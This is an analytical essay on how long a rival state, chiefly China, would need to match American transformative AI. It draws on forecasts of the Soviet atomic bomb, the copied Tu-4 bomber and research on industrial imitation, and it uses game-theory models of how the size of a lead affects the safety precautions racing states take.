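# How long a rival state would take to match transformative AI, and how that shapes the race to build it

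## What it means for a rival to catch up

Transformative AI is AI able to change the economy or the balance of military power on the scale of an industrial revolution. If one state builds it first, its rivals will want it too and will need time to get it. How long each state expects catching up to take affects how hard it races, how much risk it accepts, and whether it would slow down, strike first or sign an agreement.

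The term "transformative AI" goes back to Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky meant AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Most people who encounter this definition misunderstand it, according to Muehlhauser in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*. A chatbot that saves office workers an hour a day falls well short. AI that could outperform people in a wide array of jobs might qualify, and so might AI that did enough original science to hasten some other technology with effects that large. The definition doesn't require AI to surpass people at everything, as a superintelligence would.

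### Why states see a race

In September 2026, President Donald Trump played down the need for checks on AI, saying that he worried about losing America's lead over China and that winning would help with the risks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recounts that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission had already urged a programme in 2024 to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities), similar to the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs.

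Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the argument at length. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, expects transformative AI by 2028. It argues that a state could field a new military capability within weeks of a model acquiring it, and that a lead in AI would widen into a lead in semiconductors, biotechnology and materials. It also fears that AI will free authoritarian governments from their dependence on human enforcers. Anthropic is not a neutral source, because it competes with the Chinese companies whose access to chips it wants to restrict, but many people in Washington share these concerns. The most extreme concern is that a rival could gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all others.

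Some people dispute that there is a single race. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher who testified to a US House committee, described Chinese policymakers as pursuing several other contests, such as making models cheaper to run, spreading them through the economy and building them into robots and vehicles. By this account, AGI is not their goal, although some Chinese companies talk about it. The guest in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin* rejects the claim that America must run as fast as possible because China will not slow down. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) contrasts Trump's claim of American leadership with Xi Jinping's statement that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". Even Anthropic dislikes the word "race", because it suggests a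 finish line after which one side has won for good.

A state that is not trying to catch up will take longer, so these objections affect the timeline, but they do not remove the problem. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay first published in *Foreign Affairs*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) consider a world in which China holds back from the frontier. They expect that China would start racing almost overnight if the United States reached superintelligence.

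The United States and China are the usual pair because no other country is close. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that these two countries have the best models, most of the research and most of the computing power; Europe has money and talent but has shown little interest in competing. Their resources are far from equal. Chan compares the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in 2026 with the roughly $53 billion that Alibaba, one of China's largest AI developers, planned to invest over three years.

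### How developers make a frontier model

The frontier is the highest level of AI capability anyone has reached by a given date. The leader is the state whose developers are at the frontier, and the follower is the rival state behind it. At present American developers lead by some months.

A frontier model starts as a design for a very large network of simple calculations. Developers run vast amounts of text, computer code and images through it on thousands of specialised chips. The model makes predictions, and the training software measures how wrong they are and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the network to improve the next ones. After a huge number of repetitions, developers train the model further on tasks such as programming, where software can often check the answers.

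The numbers this process produces are the model's weights. Kimi-K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion of them. They are stored in a computer file, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Moonshot gave its weights away, as Chinese developers often do, while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs secret.

Compute, the computing power used to train, test and run AI models, is the most expensive ingredient. A developer has to divide it among serving customers, research to make models more capable, and research to make them safer (Gan 2026, *Agreements Have a Clock*). Compute also helps improve the other ingredients, because researchers need it to run the experiments that lead to better training methods. Data and skilled people matter too, and China has plenty of both, but it is short of chips, so American policy concentrates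 on them.

A follower can advance through its own research or through diffusion. Its own research covers the progress it would make without learning anything from the leader. Diffusion covers the progress it gains from the leader by any route, including published ideas, hired staff and theft. One route specific to AI is distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

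### Three meanings of "cloning"

People who ask how long China would need to "clone" an American system may mean any of three things, and the answers can differ by years.

A rival state can catch up by having spies or hackers steal a model's weights, which gives it all the model's abilities on the day of the theft. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that without government help, companies may be unable to prevent such thefts by determined states. The theft does not give the rival the knowledge, staff and equipment that produced the model, which it will need to build the next one.

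A rival can catch up by **matching the leader's performance**, which means training its own model to do equally well on the tasks that matter. The model's design may differ from the leader's, and the rival may have learned much or little from the leader. Most published comparisons of American and Chinese AI concern this kind of catching up. A rival can catch up on some tasks before others, for example in programming before mathematics.

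**Matching the scale of use.** A state with more chips can run more copies of a model, or run them faster. If the leader has enough chips to run a million copies of a model that does the work of an engineer, a follower with identical weights and a tenth of the computing power can run only a hundred thousand. scaling01 argues that in a war or an all-out race, it would make a real difference whether a country had a million of the latest chips or only older and slower ones. Sullivan and Feldman similarly distinguish the software, which may be easy to copy, from the hardware, infrastructure and people behind it, which are not.

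Scale can also favour the follower. Anthropic concedes that China could make up for somewhat weaker models by deploying them faster across its economy and security services. A state could therefore catch up in one of these senses and stay behind in another, so a forecast of "catching up" means little unless the forecaster says which sense is meant.

### Capability gap, lag and catch-up time

Even for performance alone, there are three ways to say how far behind a follower is.

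The capability gap is the difference in measured ability between leader and follower at one moment, in points on some scale. A common scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI gives each model a single score fitted to results on many benchmarks, or standard tests. The lag is how many months ago the leader first reached the follower's present level. The catch-up time is how many months the follower will need to reach the leader's present level.

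An analyst can measure the lag from the record of past models, but the catch-up time is always a forecast. It depends on the follower's future speed, and predicting when the two will be level also requires an assumption about whether the leader stops or continues.

An invented example shows how far these measures can diverge. Two states each gain one point a month on a scale of AI ability, and the follower is six points behind. In July of the first year, the leader's developers find a better training method and the leader starts gaining two points a month, while the follower continues at one. The last column assumes that the leader stops advancing on the given date and the follower keeps gaining one point a month.

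| Date | Leader's score | Follower's score | Capability gap (points) | Lag (months) | Catch-up time if the leader halts (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January, year 1 | 100 | 94 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| July, year 1 | 106 | 100 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| January, year 2 | 118 | 106 | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| July, year 2 | 130 | 112 | 18 | 9 | 18 |
| January, year 3 | 142 | 118 | 24 | 12 | 24 |

In January of year 2, the leader has 118 points and the follower has 106, a gap of 12. The follower is six months behind, because the leader had 106 points the previous July. But at its own speed of one point a month, the follower will need twelve months to reach 118. If the leader keeps gaining two points a month, it will have 142 by then, and the follower will never catch up unless one of them changes pace.

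The table also shows that the lag can be slow to reflect a speed-up. Between July of year 1 and January of year 2, the capability gap and the catch-up time both doubled, but the lag stayed at six months. This is because the lag depends on when the leader passed the follower's current score, and in January of year 2 that was still a time before the speed-up had any effect.

Some of the follower's speed comes from diffusion, or copying the leader, which the example has so far ignored. A leader that halts stops producing new things to copy. Suppose that in January of year 2 diffusion accounts for half of the one point the follower gains each month. If all diffusion stopped at once, the follower would gain half a point a month and need 24 months to catch up. Gan instead assumes that diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it fades as the follower approaches. Under that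 rule, the hypothetical follower needs about 17 months.

In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Both figures are judgements. People who quote "six months" as the time the United States could pause without losing its lead have confused the current lag with the catch-up time.

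### How close the contest is, and how long the prize lasts

A lag enters a race in two ways. It affects how close the contest is, and it affects how long the winner's prize lasts.

The leader risks more by pausing to test its models when the follower is close. Suppose the leader could spend three months testing a powerful model before using it to build the next one. The delay may lose it first place if the follower is two months behind, but would matter very little if the follower is two years behind. Anthropic warns that in a neck-and-neck race companies would feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A distant follower may also behave differently from a near one. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reviews the long-standing economic literature on research races, which includes models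 where laggards become discouraged or leapfrog the leader.

The prize is the time during which only the winner has transformative AI. If the loser can match it in two months, the prize is two months, which may be too little to justify a serious risk of disaster during the race. If the loser needs ten years, the winner can reorganise its economy and armed forces before anyone else can respond, so both states have far more reason to take that risk. A short lead can still be valuable, depending on what the winner could do with it. Sullivan and Feldman point out that where copying is easy, the first state's advantage may not last, but its rival would still pass through a dangerous period of vulnerability.

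If the follower gets better at copying, so that it can match any advance in three months instead of two years, the contest becomes closer and the leader has a reason to hurry. But the winner's advantage would also be shorter, which gives both sides less reason to hurry. It is not obvious which effect is stronger.

The closeness of the race and the length of the winner's monopoly can depend on different numbers. Closeness depends on the lag while both states are still building. The monopoly lasts as long as the loser takes to catch up after the winner succeeds, which depends partly on whether the winner then stops or continues. Two states could be level until the last week, and the loser could still need years to catch up if the winner's AI took over research and sped it up. Or a leader two years ahead could lose its monopoly within days if its rival stole the model weights. The AI Futures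 Project warns that security at American companies is so weak that racing to superhuman AI could give China the same capabilities right afterwards.

The same quantities matter for restraint. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capability so that safety work can keep up, and a leader that does this alone gives up some of its lead. If both states agree to pause, each has to worry about a breakout, in which the other secretly resumes development. The less time the violator needs to catch up or pull ahead, the sooner the other state has to detect the violation.

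The expected catch-up time may affect how both states behave before either has transformative AI. If each believes that the loser would soon match the winner, they might race harder because the contest is close, or less hard because the winner's lead would be so short.

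## How long it took to copy the atomic bomb and other technologies

The United States first tested an atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed on 29 August 1949, just over 49 months later. In the years between, American officials had to guess how long their monopoly would last, and they left an unusually full record of their guesses. Forecasts ranged from two years to never.

In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the historian Gordin considers predicting when a rival would copy the atomic bomb an easier problem than forecasting AGI. The forecasters had only one rival and one technology to consider, and they already understood the technology, but almost all of them were wrong.

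### What the forecasters expected

An atomic bomb needs a core of plutonium or of the form of uranium that makes up less than 1% of the natural metal. A state therefore has to find uranium ore, build an industry to produce the core material, and design a weapon around it. The forecasters mostly disagreed about which of these steps would delay the Soviet Union.

In September 1944, Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, and his colleague James Conant wrote to the Secretary of War that they expected another country to need three or four years to catch up, according to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*. They doubted that secrecy could lengthen this delay much because, as Gosling (1999) recounts in *The Manhattan Project*, they thought a free country could not keep such a secret for long.

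The *Franck Report* (1945) gave similar figures. A committee of scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, sent it to the Secretary of War that June. They wrote that once the United States had revealed the bomb, other nations might need three or four years to overcome its head start, and eight or ten to draw level if American work continued. The shorter estimate assumes that American work stops. The committee did not expect secrecy or control of uranium ore to stop other nations from catching up, because Soviet physicists knew enough to retrace the American work and the Soviet Union, with a fifth of the world's land, probably had uranium somewhere.

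People who had dealt with the factories tended to expect a longer delay. After meeting with executives of the companies that had built the plants, officials believed the United States had a three-to-ten-year lead in production facilities, according to the Department of Energy's *Debate Over How to Use the Bomb*.

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, gave the longest estimates. Gordin reports three from the autumn of 1945. In September Groves thought the Soviet Union would need seven to ten years at a normal peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives that another country would need five to 20 years. In November he told the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) that a nation working in complete secrecy would need 15 to 20 years, more likely 20. With open help from the United States, Britain and Switzerland (which made precision machinery), it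 would need five to seven. The November figures all assumed the United States made no further progress.

Groves based his estimate on the industrial work a bomb required. He expected a serious rival to master the basic science in about two years. But the plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, had drawn on more than 10,000 subcontractors. At least half of them needed special know-how, and American industry had taken over 18 months to learn some of it. A rival would also have to train managers and workers who could run such plants. When the chairman asked whether the estimate was a guess, Groves said it was, and that the true figure might be 40 or 50 years.

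Many physicists expected a Soviet bomb sooner. Leo Szilard told Congress in October 1945 that it might take six years, and Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated five years in 1946. But Arthur Compton, who had directed the Chicago laboratory, said in 1948 that the Soviet Union would need at least four more years, and that he would not be surprised if it had no bomb before 1970. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the design of the bomb at Los Alamos, also expected a long delay, and later called this "a bad guess".

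In October 1946, American intelligence analysts estimated that the Soviet Union would build its first atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, finds that their later forecasts became more precise but less accurate because they increasingly favoured 1953. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) gave President Truman mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. An interagency committee kept those dates on 1 July 1949. In a covering note, the State Department said the analysts now had proof of a large Soviet programme to make heavy water, which some reactors need to produce plutonium. If the Soviet Union used only reactors of that kind, it could not have enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951.

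| Forecast | Expected date of the first Soviet bomb | Compared with August 1949 |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant, September 1944 | 1947 to 1948 | One to two years early |
| Franck Report, June 1945 | 1948 to 1949 | Right at the later end |
| Groves, November 1945, if the rival worked in secrecy | 1960 to 1965 | 11 to 16 years late |
| Bethe and Seitz, 1946 | 1951 | About two years late |
| CIA, July 1948 | Mid-1953 (earliest mid-1950) | Nearly four years late |
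| Joint intelligence committee, July 1949 | Mid-1953 (earliest mid-1950) | Nearly four years late |

On 3 September 1949, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive dust from a Soviet atomic test, and Truman announced the test on 23 September. Three days before the announcement, CIA analysts still did not know they were wrong and produced another paper naming mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb (Burr, 2009). Burr edited the declassified records for the National Security Archive.

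### Why the forecasts missed

The worst mistake in the intelligence estimates was to overestimate how scarce uranium was. The United States and Britain had secretly bought up 97% of the world's known supply. Groves knew this and most outside commentators did not, which helps explain why people with more access to secrets often gave longer estimates. But uranium had few uses before the war, so hardly anyone had looked for it, and it turned out to be reasonably plentiful. The Soviet Union mined low-grade ore at home and took more from the territory its army had occupied. By July 1949 American analysts thought it was obtaining 570 to 850 tons of uranium oxide a year, including 470 to 700 from outside its borders, mainly from Saxony and Czechoslovakia.

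There had been evidence of this for years. From December 1946, an engineer at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was making very pure calcium and sending it to the Soviet Union. Such calcium can separate uranium metal from its ore, and Steury knows of no other use for so much of it. The works shipped 30 tons a month, while the whole United States produced three to five tons a year. At that rate, Soviet plants could be producing up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts rejected that figure because it did not fit their estimate of Soviet uranium reserves, which came from pre-war geological surveys. When the CIA raised its estimate of the reserves in 1948, it predicted more Soviet bombs but did not bring forward the date it expected the first one.

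The analysts also used the American project as a timetable. In June 1947 they believed that the Soviet Union had at best a small experimental reactor, like the one American scientists first ran in December 1942. The Americans had gone from that reactor to a bomb in about 31 months, so the analysts calculated that the Soviet Union could not have one before January 1950. Steury considers the American experience a poor guide, since the Soviet Union had spies and captured German scientists and knew that a bomb would work. But the Soviet Union took almost the same time, starting its first reactor on 25 December 1946 and testing a bomb 32 months later. The analysts had counted from a date about five months too late, and had treated the actual Soviet schedule as an unlikely extreme.

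Groves was largely right about the obstacles. Gordin accepts that the shortage of uranium and ruined heavy industry slowed the Soviet project most. But Groves did not foresee how much Stalin would sacrifice to get past them. Stalin could put the bomb ahead of the needs of an impoverished population, strip factories from Eastern Europe and send prospectors across Central Asia. The physicists predicted the date more accurately partly by luck, because they paid less attention to the industrial problems that Stalin forced his country to overcome.

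Many forecasters were also vague about what they were forecasting. "Having the bomb" could mean a working reactor, a first test, a stockpile or a force able to reach American cities. Gordin thinks this vagueness helped people keep repeating "five years" in 1945, 1947 and 1949, without subtracting the time that had passed. These milestones could be years apart. Burr notes that the Soviet Union had only a handful of deliverable weapons by the end of 1951 and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. The vagueness does not excuse the CIA, whose estimates explicitly concerned the first bomb.

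### What espionage saved

The Soviet Union had several spies inside the Manhattan Project. One of them, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on a detailed description of the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki, and the first Soviet bomb was nearly a copy. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the standard history of the Soviet project, David Holloway estimates that intelligence saved the Soviets one or two years, and Burr gives the same figure.

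Without spies, the Soviet Union might have tested its first bomb between August 1950 and August 1951. Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee had forecast January 1951, which would have been about right. The CIA's most probable date would still have been about two years late, so the spies it did not know about explain only part of its error.

The saving was modest because, even with a stolen design, the Soviet Union still had to find the ore, build the reactors and learn to run them to produce plutonium. Groves had told the senators that the hardest part of the American project was preparing the material, and that he would worry less about repeating the work at Los Alamos. Soviet physicists also checked much of the stolen information by experiment, in case it was wrong or the Americans had planted it. They had a lighter and more powerful design of their own, but the project's leaders chose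 to test the American one first because they knew it worked. The Soviet Union tested an improved design in September 1951.

American officials had made a similar estimate of the value of information. In 1946 a government committee that included Bush, Conant and Groves considered how much the United States would have to reveal to negotiate international control of atomic energy. In its letter introducing *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), the committee estimated that the disclosures might save a well-equipped nation up to a year of a five-year effort, and very little if the effort was slower.

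### Sharing control or keeping the monopoly

People who expected a short monopoly tended to favour sharing control of the bomb. Bush and Conant thought that the Soviet Union was three or four years from building one, so they proposed that nations exchange scientific information freely under an international organisation with access to every atomic laboratory and plant. Groves thought the Soviet Union would need 20 years, and believed that the bomb would give the United States a lasting military and diplomatic advantage. James Byrnes, the incoming Secretary of State, wanted to use the monopoly to make the Soviet Union more manageable. A few Americans suggested attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb.

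The influence between forecasts and policies seems to have run both ways. Gordin notes that the Air Force, which would deliver American bombs, expected a Soviet bomb soon, while the Navy, which feared becoming obsolete, expected a long wait. Each service could find data to support the date that suited it.

In *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), written that September, Henry Stimson argued that whether the Soviet Union took four years or 20 to build the bomb mattered much less than whether it was a willing partner when it succeeded. He proposed that the United States approach Moscow directly and offer to stop work on the bomb if the Soviet Union and Britain did the same. He admitted that this might lead to a Soviet bomb a little sooner. But if the United States kept negotiating with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip", he expected the Soviet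 Union to work harder on its own bomb and trust the Americans less.

Truman told Stimson that he agreed, but never committed himself to the plan. He was also under public pressure. According to the Department of Energy, polls that month found that about 70% of the public and over 90% of the members of Congress questioned objected to sharing atomic secrets. In October he named Britain and Canada, but not the Soviet Union, as the first partners for talks. The United States proposed a plan for international control at the United Nations in 1946, but could not reach agreement with the Soviet Union. Nobody can know whether an earlier approach would have worked. Stalin had already ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, three weeks before Stimson wrote.

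Franck's committee also argued that if an international agreement was unlikely, the United States should delay revealing the bomb, because rivals would join the race only reluctantly while they were unsure such a weapon was possible. By this reasoning, the attack on Hiroshima shortened the time the Soviet Union needed to catch up.

### The Tu-4, a copied bomber

The Soviet Union also copied the B-29, the American bomber that had dropped the atomic bombs. In 1944 three B-29s made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after missions against Japanese targets. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it interned the crews and kept the planes. In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to reproduce them. Tupolev's engineers took one apart to measure every piece, used another for flight training and kept the third intact for reference.

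Even with complete B-29s to copy, Soviet engineers could not reproduce everything. The American sheet metal came in fractions of an inch, but Soviet mills rolled theirs in millimetres, so the engineers had to recalculate the strength and weight of many parts. They also fitted Soviet engines and guns. The copy, the Tu-4, first flew on 19 May 1947, and the Soviet Union eventually built about 850.

The Tu-4, the Soviet copy of the B-29, first flew 23 months after Stalin ordered it. Boeing had taken 25 months to get the B-29 from the American government's order for prototypes, in August 1940, to its first flight, in September 1942. Copying spared the Soviet Union many design decisions and much risk, but it hardly shortened the time from order to first flight. The total lag was longer, at 56 months between the two first flights, and before the end of 1947 the United States had also flown a jet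 bomber, the B-47. But the Tu-4 did not have to match the newest American bomber to be useful. In October 1949 American Air Force planners believed that it could already carry an atomic bomb to the north-western United States and return, according to Burr.

### Other races between states

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose *Superintelligence* (2014) popularized the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, compiled a table of when states acquired strategically important technologies. The table below shows his years for the United States and the Soviet Union, and its last column adds more exact intervals where the events have clear dates.

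| Technology | United States | Soviet Union | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion (hydrogen) bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 9 months |
| Satellite launch | 1958 | 1957 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | 1961 | 1961 | Under a month |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | 1959 | 1960 | About a year |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | 1970 | 1975 | About five years |

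These intervals are lags between one state's success and another's, and we can learn little from most of them about how long copying takes. The United States put a man in space within a month of the Soviet Union because both had already worked on rockets for years. Followers that began later or had less money took much longer. China tested a fission bomb in 1964 and sent its first astronaut into orbit in 2003, 42 years after the first human spaceflight.

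How long the Soviet Union took to match the American hydrogen bomb depends on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* describes how the Soviet test of August 1953, nine months after the first American one, shocked the United States. But that device used a simpler design and had a much smaller yield. The Soviet Union did not test a two-stage bomb of the American kind until November 1955, three years after the first American test.

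Bostrom used the table to ask whether one AI project could pull decisively ahead of the rest. He reasoned that if rivals are usually months or a few years apart, the answer depends on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that took days, the leader could finish before anyone else began, but if it took many years, several projects would probably go through it together.

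### Imitation in industry and in modern weapons

Famous races are a small and unusual sample. Edwin Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner studied copying more systematically in *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), using data from companies on 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. For each product, they compared the innovator's cost and time with an imitator's, counting everything from applied research to the start of sales.

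Imitation took about 70% as long as innovation on average and cost about 65% as much, but both figures varied widely. For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as innovation, usually because rivals lacked the know-how that the innovator had gained from long experience with similar products. Patents typically raised the cost of imitation by only about 11%, though by more for drugs. Competitors copied about 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

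The Soviet bomb falls at the slow end of this range. The all-out Soviet effort took four years, while the American project took about three and a half by Gordin's count. These ratios also measure only the imitator's working time, so a company that starts two years after its competitor and works 30% faster may still finish far behind.

Modern weapons may be harder to copy than the Tu-4 was. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that weapons have become too complex for a follower to learn to make them by studying plans or captured examples. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had about 1,000 lines of software, and the F-22 had 1.7 million. Adding parts creates more ways for them to interfere with one another. Engineers learn to prevent this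 through years of trial and error, and much of what they learn stays in the habits of their organisations.

Gilli and Gilli test the argument on two cases. Before the First World War, Germany sought to match HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete. Britain completed it in December 1906, and Germany had a comparable ship in service by October 1909. China took much longer to match the American F-22 fighter, although it had money, access to foreign suppliers and an extensive cyber espionage programme. The F-22 entered service in 2005 and China's J-20 in 2017, at first without the advanced engines its designers wanted. Two cases cannot establish a trend, and the J-20 eventually entered service in large numbers. But the comparison makes it hard to believe that theft alone quickly closes a gap when the product is that complex.

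Adopting a technology may take longer than acquiring it. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz argues that adoption may require armed forces to retrain people, change career paths and abandon methods that have worked before. Britain had the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but the American and Japanese navies were the ones that learned to build their fleets around carriers. Horowitz expects an innovation to spread slowly if it is expensive or requires a lot of reorganisation. By his account, the atomic bomb was expensive but required far less reorganisation than carriers did, so a state that could build one could soon threaten to use it.

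Horowitz's distinction between having a technology and using it well applies to the leader as well as the follower. Either may need years after developing the technology to use it well, so a follower with more adaptable institutions could overtake the leader in practical use even while its research is still behind.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

AI differs from these precedents most in how easily the finished product can be copied. Tupolev had three working B-29s and still needed almost two years to build another, while stolen model weights work immediately. None of the 48 products that Mansfield and colleagues studied could be copied nearly that quickly.

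Making the next model is more like making plutonium, because it takes scarce equipment and experienced staff. Judging by the precedents, stolen designs would save a follower some of this work, but perhaps not much if it is mainly short of chips. Skill may spread more easily than in the 1940s, because AI researchers publish many of their methods, change employers and can test an idea in software without building a factory. A model's basic design can fit into a few pages of code. The complexity that Gilli and Gilli describe lies more in the chips and the machines that make them.

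Chips now play a role similar to uranium's in the American estimates. The leader tries to control them, and analysts judge the follower's speed by its supply. Unlike uranium, advanced chips can't be found by prospecting, but a state can smuggle them, rent them abroad or learn to make them, and it has good reason to hide how many it has. In 1947 the American analysts trusted their estimate of the uranium supply over a direct sign of production that contradicted it.

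Analysts today can measure China's lag in AI far more easily than the CIA could measure the Soviet lag on the bomb, at least for the models that developers choose to release. Chinese developers regularly publish models that anyone can compare with American ones. The CIA had no agents on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union did not even announce its successful test.

It does not show how fast China would move if its government made transformative AI an overriding goal. In November 1945 Groves told senators that he knew of no country pursuing the bomb anywhere near as vigorously as the United States had, but Stalin had begun an all-out effort three months earlier.

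## How the size of a lead changes the risks a state will take

Before the first atomic test in July 1945, the physicist Edward Teller feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed this was very unlikely, but Teller and some colleagues kept worrying until the test was over. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, think the United States put speed first partly because it did not know how far Germany had got with its own bomb. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail.

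A state in a race can usually go faster by taking fewer precautions, and how many it drops depends on how far ahead or behind it thinks it is. There have been too few such races to study statistically, so most of what researchers can say about them comes from game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose. Nobody has measured the quantities in these models, so the results show the direction of an effect and what it depends on, but not how large it would be in practice.

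### How much safety a lead can buy

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built the model that most later ones start from. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a number that represents its talent, money and equipment, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster, so a winner with a safety level of 0.4 has a 60% chance of causing one.

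A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team receives 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how bad the team considers a rival's success compared with a disaster. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two states know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by D. Call the leader's safety level s.

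1. If the follower lets the leader win, it receives 1 − e with probability s, which is worth (1 − e)s on average.
2. To win instead, the follower must make up the difference in capability by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. Winning is then worth about s − D.
3. Overtaking pays if s − D is greater than (1 − e)s. Rearranging, it pays if s is greater than D/e.
4. The leader therefore keeps its safety at D/e. If it took more care, the follower would overtake it. If it took less, it would add danger for nothing, because it is already winning.

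If D/e comes to 1 or more, the leader can take full precautions. Armstrong and colleagues give the same rule.

With e = 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.4. The follower could overtake by cutting its own safety to 0.2, which would give it a 20% chance of a payoff of 1. Letting the leader win gives it a 40% chance of a payoff of 0.5. Both options are worth 0.2, so the follower gains nothing by overtaking. With a lead of 0.1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2, so halving the lead raises the probability of disaster from 60% to 80%.

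| Lead (D) | Leader's safety if e = 0.25 | Leader's safety if e = 0.5 | Leader's safety if e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

States could reach this outcome without doing the algebra. Each might trim its precautions slightly to get ahead, see the other do the same, and trim again. Armstrong and colleagues call this a ratchet. If the two states are exactly level, it continues until neither takes any precautions.

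The lead in this model has the same units as safety, so it can be converted into months. If full precautions would delay a project by 12 months compared with none, a lead of 0.2 is 2.4 months, and with e = 0.5 the leader needs a six-month lead to take every precaution. If researchers found safety methods that cut the delay to four months, a two-month lead would be enough. Whether a six-month lead is comfortable therefore depends on how long the precautions take.

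Reducing enmity has the same effect as lengthening the lead. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) applies the model to companies that promise to give away part of their winnings. If each pledges half the prize to causes they all value as highly as their own profits, enmity falls by half, and a lead of 0.1 supports a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2. If they regard the donations as 40% as bad as a disaster, the same pledge raises safety only to 0.32. Bova and colleagues concede that a company with transformative AI might be powerful enough to break its promise. It would be even harder to hold a victorious state to such a promise.

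Other assumptions can reverse the effect of a lead. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that must decide whether to use a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower uses the technology only if it catches up. But according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the same research finds that when the states are very hostile, a larger gap makes the race more dangerous.

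### Why knowing the lead can make things worse

The analysis so far assumes that both states know exactly how far apart they are. Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know less. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, differences in capability tend to be large compared with anything a team could gain by skipping precautions. For two teams, their formulas give the following probabilities of disaster.

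| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Neither team knows any capability, even its own | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Risk here is always lowest when a team does not know whether it is strong or weak, because it then cannot tell whether cutting corners would help it.

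Learning about the rival's capability can make disaster more or less likely. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if the other is weak too. When both teams know each other's capabilities, the winner takes risks whenever the two are close, even if both are strong. At high μ, two teams are much more likely to be close in capability than to both be weak, so the extra knowledge makes disaster more likely. At low enmity and low μ, it makes disaster less likely, as the fourth row shows.

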